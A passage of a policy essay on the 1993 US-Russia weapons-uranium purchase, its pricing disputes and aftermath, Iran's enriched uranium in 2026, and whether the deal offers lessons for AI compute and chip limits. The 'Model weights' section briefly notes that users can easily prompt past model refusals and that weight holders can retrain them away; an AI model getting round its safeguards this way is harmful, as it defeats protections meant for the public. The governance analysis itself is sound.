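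Neff's two articles don't entirely agree about this. In 1998 he calculated that USEC's profits would roughly triple if the deal collapsed, based on the company's statement that it could produce additional SWU for less than it paid Russia. By 2001 he argued that this was true only for small volumes, because the electricity needed to replace all the Russian enrichment would cost too much. He also found that USEC had earned about $30 on each Russian SWU until 2000, because of old high-priced contracts and credits inherited from the government. If the later figures are right, USEC had more to gain from keeping the deal and paying Russia less. In May 2000 it proposed a price formula under which, by Neff's estimate, it would have paid $73 per SWU a year later and resold it at $105. So Timbie's reply is convincing about whether USEC would keep buying, but not about whether it would pay a fair price.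 A 1997 memorandum also helped by giving the government a procedure for replacing the company, which made the threat to do so believable.

### A creditor and a new price

In January 2000 Noga, a Swiss trading company, sued in New York and Kentucky to collect on a Swedish arbitration award against Russia. The award concerned a 1991 contract to exchange food and consumer goods for oil. American payments for the LEU passed through New York banks, and Russia's natural uranium was stored in Kentucky. Russia halted shipments in May because it feared that Noga would seize both. In June, Clinton used emergency powers to block every transfer of Russian assets connected with the deal unless the Treasury licensed it. This prevented Noga from seizing the money and uranium, and deliveries soon resumed.

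The price was not settled until 2002. The 1996 contract tied it to American inflation, so it had climbed to about $90 per SWU by 2001 while market prices fell. USEC and Tenex submitted a market-based formula to their governments three times. The Bush administration withheld approval until USEC promised to build a modern enrichment plant, then approved the formula the next day, 19 June 2002. From 2003, Russia received a discounted average of the previous three years' published prices. USEC had to buy at least 5.5 million SWU a year and make up the earlier shortfall. The two sides could also adjust the formula to ensure Russia earned at least $7.5 billion from enrichment by 2013.

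### What Russia earned and what taxpayers paid

After inflation, Russia earned roughly what Neff and Mikhailov had planned. It received about $17 billion in total, compared with the $12 billion that both sides had expected. But the $12 billion assumed 1993 prices, and American consumer prices had risen by about 40 percent by 2006, near the middle of the main deliveries.

Falkenrath and others described the purchase of Russian weapons uranium as free for American taxpayers. That stopped being true in October 1998, when Congress appropriated $325 million to buy 10,500 tonnes of natural uranium. Timbie puts all the government's purchases of natural uranium at about half a billion dollars, and the monitoring program also needed public money. The government paid about $31 a kilogram for the 10,500 tonnes. Neff gave the market price at the time as $25, and thought the uranium was worth only about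 $15 to a buyer who had to hold it for years. By those figures, the government overpaid by $60 million to $170 million.

The US government did get the uranium, though. It paid about $12 a pound, and uranium was trading at more than $40 a pound in 2009, when the ten-year ban on selling it ended. On paper, the purchase was a good investment for taxpayers. The promise that the deal would cost them nothing probably did more damage than the expense itself. Neff described White House officials who refused for months to consider buying any of the uranium because they thought Russia should take whatever the market offered.

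### Dependence on Russian fuel

By the early 2000s the program supplied nearly half of the enriched uranium used in American reactors. USEC stopped production at its Ohio plant in May 2001, which left the country with one working enrichment plant, at Paducah, Kentucky. Critics could reasonably say that the United States had reduced the danger from Russian weapons uranium but had come to rely too heavily on Russia for reactor fuel.

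The American plants would have struggled even without the Russian imports. They used gaseous diffusion, a method from the 1940s that consumes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, whereas modern centrifuges need around 50. France shut its own diffusion plant in 2012. The imports brought the American closures forward, but USEC's failure to replace the plants was more serious. It had promised 3.5 million SWU of new capacity by 2011 and never built it. The company closed Paducah in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. In 2001 Neff had doubted that any company answerable to shareholders would spend its profits from cheap Russian fuel on expensive production at home. He proposed bringing in a second buyer to compete with USEC, but the government kept USEC as the only buyer.

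American power companies kept buying from Russia after 2013, but the fuel was now ordinary LEU, not LEU made from weapons uranium. Russia was supplying about a quarter of their enrichment when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In May 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian LEU, with waivers until the end of 2027 for buyers who have no alternative. The uranium deal had made Tenex a familiar supplier, but the more direct cause of the later dependence on Russia was a 2008 amendment to the Suspension Agreement. It let Russia sell newly enriched uranium, up to about a fifth of the American market, once the deal ended. The Suspension Agreement, signed in 1992 to settle a trade dispute that began with the Soviet Union, is still in force.

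### Why Russia stopped at 500 tonnes

Russia still had several hundred tonnes of HEU in 2013. Timbie had suggested in 2004 that the two countries aim to convert another 500 tonnes, and that Russia might agree more readily if it could sell the fuel directly to power companies instead of through USEC. The 2008 amendment allowed Russia to sell directly without requiring it to dilute any more HEU. Congress offered Russia a larger share of the market if it continued diluting HEU, but Russia did not accept the offer.

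The remaining uranium still had commercial value, since diluting it at the old rate would have saved Russia natural uranium worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But Russia was no longer poor enough to need the sale, and its officials had said since the mid-2000s that they would not renew a deal they thought Russia had accepted out of weakness. A second 500 tonnes would also have taken most of the remaining uranium, whereas the first 500 had come from an arsenal far larger than Russia could maintain.

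### Plutonium and American uranium

In 2000 the two countries agreed that each would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, mainly by turning it into reactor fuel. The plan resembled the uranium deal, but fuel sales could not cover its cost. Plutonium is so toxic and difficult to handle that fuel made from it costs more than ordinary uranium fuel, even if the plutonium is free. Both governments therefore had to finance the work themselves.

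The cost of an American fuel plant in South Carolina rose until the Energy Department abandoned the project in 2018. The department decided instead to mix the plutonium with other material and bury it in New Mexico. Russia had already objected that the United States could dig up the plutonium and recover it, because burial would not change its isotopes as a reactor would. President Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing both this objection and hostile American actions. Monitored disposal had still not begun when Russia formally withdrew in October 2025.

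The United States has had more success with its own HEU. It declared about 174 tonnes surplus in 1994 and has since diluted most of it, some for commercial reactors. In 2005 it withdrew another 200 tonnes from weapons use but reserved most of it to fuel submarines and aircraft carriers. Some of the diluted uranium goes to a civilian power station in Tennessee that also makes tritium, a gas used in American warheads. The HEU Agreement would not have allowed Russian uranium to be used this way.

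### Iran's 60 percent uranium

Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to RFE/RL's *Who Would Take Iran’s Uranium?* (2026). If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure. At their full rate, the Russian plants diluted the same weight of HEU in less than a week.

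A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the two governments reached a memorandum that required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute the uranium in return for sanctions relief, as AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported. The text specified "down-blending on site" under the agency's supervision. *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* (DeCamp, 2026) points out that Washington had given up its demand to remove the material, and that Iran had offered before the war to dilute it. The memorandum left the details to 60 days of talks, which ran out in August without a settlement, according to RT's *Iran sends peace terms to US* (2026).

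The talks have since stalled over the same uranium. Kazakhstan has said it would help store it, but on 11 November Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported. Ten days later Vesti.az's *СМИ*, citing Al Arabiya, said Washington wanted a clear plan for eliminating the stock and a written guarantee that Iran would not resume enrichment. The guarantee matters because a country with enrichment plants can enrich diluted uranium again. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but Iran could build others.

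Payment for its uranium would give Iran little incentive to sell. At the prices in the first Russian contract, the uranium would be worth about $6 million as fuel, and at today's much higher prices perhaps a few tens of millions. By comparison, Today.az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) describes a proposed reconstruction fund of $300 billion. Washington has also offered to sell Iran uranium for a civilian program, according to the American diplomat quoted in Grenada Chronicle's *Mike Waltz* (2026). The stock is valuable to Iran mainly as a bargaining chip, which it would lose by selling.

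Checking the work would also be harder than in Russia. The Americans accepted that Russia would keep hundreds of tonnes outside the deal, but in Iran about 42 kilograms left out would be enough for a bomb. Inspectors would need to know where all the uranium is before dilution began, and Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since June 2025. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to let them in (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran has still not said what happened to the uranium.

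## From Richard Rhodes's history to proposals for AI, 2010–2026

Iran's uranium is an obvious candidate for another deal of this kind, but AI is a much less obvious one. Many writers have compared AI with nuclear weapons, but hardly any mention the uranium purchase. AI researchers seem to read Richard Rhodes, whose *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* won a Pulitzer Prize, more than any other nuclear historian.

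### Rhodes on turning warheads into fuel

Rhodes covered the years of the uranium deal in *The Twilight of the Bombs* (2010), the last of his four books on the nuclear age. Woolf describes its contents most fully, in a review with the same title. They include the search for Iraq's weapons program, the failed Moscow coup of 1991, the return of Soviet warheads to Russia, and Operation Sapphire, in which the United States took 581 kilograms of HEU out of Kazakhstan. The purchase from Russia involved about 860 times as much HEU, but neither Woolf nor the other reviewers cited below mention it. Rhodes may discuss it, but it is unlikely to be one of the book's main stories.

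The book does describe a stranger way to get rid of warheads. Rocky Flats Facts' *Twilight of the Bombs*, a post on a personal website, quotes a passage about a private Russian company that presented an American delegation with a plan to vaporise 20,000 weapon cores in a single 100-kiloton explosion deep underground. The explosion would have trapped about 62 tons of plutonium in molten rock. This was probably the company that von Hippel remembered selling nuclear explosions as a service.

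Rhodes took the danger of stolen highly enriched uranium (HEU) seriously. The Christian Science Monitor's review of his book *The Twilight of the Bombs* quotes his reason for thinking that terrorists might be able to build a bomb. The physicist Luis Alvarez had observed that a little stolen HEU could explode "just by dropping one piece onto another by hand".

Rhodes spoke about reactor fuel in a San Francisco talk on 21 September 2010. According to *Twilight of the Bombs* (2010), the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, he had opposed nuclear power until his research made him a strong supporter. One benefit he named was that thousands of warheads could be diluted into useful reactor fuel. Russia had by then been shipping such fuel for 15 years.

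Rhodes also thought about disarmament in terms of delay. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him shortly before the film *Oppenheimer* came out in 2023. In the interview, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, Rhodes points out that a missile takes about 30 minutes to get from Missouri to Moscow. He estimates that an attack would take three hours if both sides kept their warheads ten miles from the missiles. If nobody had any bombs and the ore was in a warehouse, an attack might take six months or a year, giving inspectors time to notice.

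Reviewers admired Rhodes's history more than his forecasts. Rhodes wrote that the world was "well along the way" to eliminating nuclear weapons. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, replied that the weapons still had determined supporters in the United States, Russia, France, Pakistan and Israel. Russia's later refusal to dilute a second 500 tonnes fits Perkovich's view better than Rhodes's.

Rhodes had not known that his first book had become a cult classic among people working on AI until Patel told him. He thought AI would be at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. He favoured governing it with laws, which he thought had had some success with nuclear weapons. He did not mention the uranium deal in that part of the conversation, and he did not suggest converting AI to safer uses.

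### Who has connected the deal with AI

The most direct link so far between the uranium deal and AI is a question from participants in a Columbia University seminar on the deal. The seminar, held on 16 June 2025, was the first of three planned at yearly intervals. *2025 Working Seminar* (2025), published by the university's AC4, lists the questions that participants wanted to examine later, including what parallels exist between undoing nuclear threats through the deal and the need to "undo" risks such as military uses of AI. The seminar summary does not answer this question or offer a design.

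Otherwise, AI appears in this literature mainly as a source of demand for the fuel. Seminar participants thought AI's energy use might give countries another reason to burn surplus weapons material. Hughes, a former Energy Department official, makes a similar point in the history *Megatons Into Megawatts* (2025) and adds that AI will rival nuclear weapons in military applications.

No fuller proposal has turned up. The best evidence of this gap is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found by searching academic databases, preprints and the web. The studies discuss the Manhattan Project, the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The review does not mention the uranium deal, though somebody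 may have made the comparison elsewhere or since.

One likely reason is that most writers on AI want to stop people from acquiring something, whereas in the uranium deal Russia gave up material it already had.

### The closest published designs

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit AI training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips carry out.

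Nobody would be allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model.

The limits apply to new training, so people could keep using the AI they have, including models that took more computation to train than the limits allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

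To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. The rules would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. Under that draft, countries would have 120 days to move all such clusters to declared sites that inspectors can visit.

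A cluster small enough to escape the limit on chips would be too slow to exceed the limit on training quickly. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Other proposals put more weight on sharing the benefits. "Chips for Peace", which O'Keefe published in 2024, is named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. As Hatz summarises it, participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a similar Secure Chips Agreement, built on existing export controls. Both plans reward countries for accepting limits on what they may obtain, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but neither includes buying back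 a dangerous stockpile.

Baker's 2023 study of where nuclear treaty verification had succeeded and failed is closer to the transparency measures in Russia. According to Hatz, Baker concluded that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than the nuclear verification that had worked. That would require inspectors to concentrate on things they can verify, such as chips, and governments to develop the methods in advance. The uranium program supports developing methods in advance, since Russia had delivered nearly half the material before instruments covered all the blending.

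### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Critics have a good case against copying nuclear institutions for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, a scarce input that governments can keep from others. Compute comes closest. Hatz collects critics' objections, including those of Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy and is developed largely by private companies. Others point out that software is hard to detect and changes faster than institutions can respond.

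Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. Nuclear history gives people precise terms for thinking about rivalry. It also shows that governments once seriously considered proposals as radical as international control of atomic energy. And if a policy worked for uranium but would fail for AI, it is useful to find out why.

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft agreement, wants listeners to conclude from the precedents that governments have done similar things "to some extent", not that such a treaty would be normal.

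The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Hatz agrees that transferring a nuclear policy directly to AI would require close similarity, and the critics mostly attack this use. Neither position settles whether the uranium deal in particular holds lessons for AI policy, which depends on which features made the deal work and whether AI has them.

### Comparing the deal with AI, feature by feature

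Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so the judgements below are original except where they name a source.

| | Weapons uranium | Chips | Model weights | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable stock | Yes, by weight | Yes, if inspectors can find them | No | No |
| Change that lowers the danger | Dilution | None known | None known that is hard to undo | None known |
| Paying civilian market | Yes, after dilution | Yes, at full power | Yes, at full power | Yes |
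| Check at the point of conversion | Detectors on the blending pipes | Monitoring for as long as the chip works | None that rules out other copies | Interviews and whistleblowers |
| Willing seller | Russia in the 1990s | None in sight | None in sight | Some individuals |

### Chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. Nvidia dominates design, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates production, using machines from a single supplier, ASML. But Sastry and colleagues conceded in a 2024 study, which Hatz cites, that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

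The count of chips would also have to be more complete than the count of uranium ever was in Russia. A ban on large training runs would fail if one country hid enough chips for a single run, whereas every tonne of uranium diluted reduced the danger of theft, however much remained.

The larger problem is that a chip, unlike diluted uranium, keeps its full power in civilian use. A data centre with 100,000 H100s used to answer customers' questions could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours at its rated speed. Real training runs are slower, because chips wait for data and for one another, but the owner would need days at most. Rhodes applied his idea of delay only to nuclear weapons, but by that measure moving chips to civilian work gains almost no time.

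Splitting up chip clusters would be the closest equivalent to diluting uranium, because sixteen chips housed separately cannot train a large model quickly. But the chips could be trucked back together or linked by cable, and splitting a single data centre of 100,000 chips this way would give inspectors 6,250 sites to watch. The draft treaty instead gathers chips into a few places and relies on monitoring them, since they remain as capable as before.

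Under that kind of monitoring, inspectors would have to watch each chip until it wore out or somebody destroyed it, whereas reactors eventually used up the Russian uranium. Measurement errors would also matter more. The pipe instruments in Russia were useful even though they measured quantity only to within 20 percent. If inspectors lost track of 20 percent of 100,000 H100s, the missing chips could complete a prohibited run in about 14 hours at their rated speed.

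Inspectors would also need more access than the Americans had under the uranium deal, when Russia would not let them see even the shape of a metal part. Under the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, a developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over all its training code and let inspectors examine its data. Inspectors could also ask for copies of the partly trained model.

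Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz also reviews, found that more complex technologies required more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The uranium monitors used only a simple detector and a laptop, but AI has no equally simple tool yet. In another study Hatz reviews, Hickey drew on a Cold War missile treaty to argue that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, a distinction that gamma-ray readings already made for uranium.

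### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. In that sense, weights resemble HEU more than chips do. But a developer that hands over or deletes its weights may still have other copies, whereas a country that ships a kilogram of uranium no longer has it. An inspector can't rule out other copies by watching the deletion. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues noted that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are already public, and nobody can recall them.

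Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which is a little like dilution but much easier to undo. Scher and colleagues point out that users can fairly easily write prompts that get around the refusals. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, and small retraining runs would fall below the limits in the draft agreement. Recovering HEU from reactor fuel, by contrast, takes an enrichment plant. Even if a developer could permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model, outsiders could not tell whether the developer had kept a copy of the original model.

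A developer can also keep a model's weights to itself and restrict who uses the model. For example, the developer of a model that is very good at finding software flaws could let only trusted security teams use it, to repair their own systems. The weights would stay on the developer's servers, and customers would receive only the model's answers. This partly resembles the uranium deal, in which Russia kept the HEU in its own plants and shipped only the diluted product.

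But each shipment reduced Russia's stock, while the developer still has the full capability after every sale. The answers can also do harm, because a description of a flaw is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Safety therefore depends on choosing the right customers. Russia sold to one American company under American monitoring, but nobody outside the developer would necessarily check who had been given access or what they were doing with it.

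### Skills

Russian weapons designers knew as much after the uranium deal as before it. That was tolerable because building a bomb also requires HEU or plutonium, and because the income gave people in the nuclear plants a reason to stay in their jobs.

Better methods produce more capable AI models with the same compute, and Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their limit will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. An AI limit might therefore have to keep falling, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changed between 1993 and 2013, so negotiators could agree on 500 tonnes without having to revise it. The related draft treaty would let the head of its inspection agency change the AI limits immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous.

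The draft agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Secrecy alone would probably not contain the knowledge. In a 2022 study also included in Hatz's review, Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos.

Paying experts to do safer work is the part of Neff's plan that would transfer most easily to AI. Governments could fund AI researchers to work on safety or on defence against attacks. But they would have to offer much more than Russia's unpaid nuclear workers needed in 1991, because leading AI researchers can choose among very well-paid jobs.

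### Finding a seller

Viktor Mikhailov had personal and financial reasons to listen to Neff. He had served on a committee that chose American targets, and Perkovich quotes his memoir, in which he recalls shuddering, on a visit to the United States in 1988, at the thought of its cities as military targets. His ministry was also short of money, and he had no other way to sell so much surplus uranium. No owner of advanced AI is in a comparable position, because companies buy chips to use them.

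The civilian market also gives AI developers the opposite incentive. Power companies could not use uranium enriched to 90 percent, so Russia had to dilute it before they would buy it. AI customers will often pay more for a stronger model, so a government that wanted a developer to weaken its models would have to compensate it for lost sales. The United States, by contrast, got fuel worth roughly what it paid.

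Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. To bring in reluctant countries, they suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions if that is not enough.

Even generous terms might fail if one side thought they would keep it behind the other. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to take the same view of AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. This objection largely did not apply to the uranium deal, because Russia kept a large nuclear arsenal and several hundred tonnes of HEU. But a ban on large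 training runs could not let either side keep an uninspected reserve of chips.
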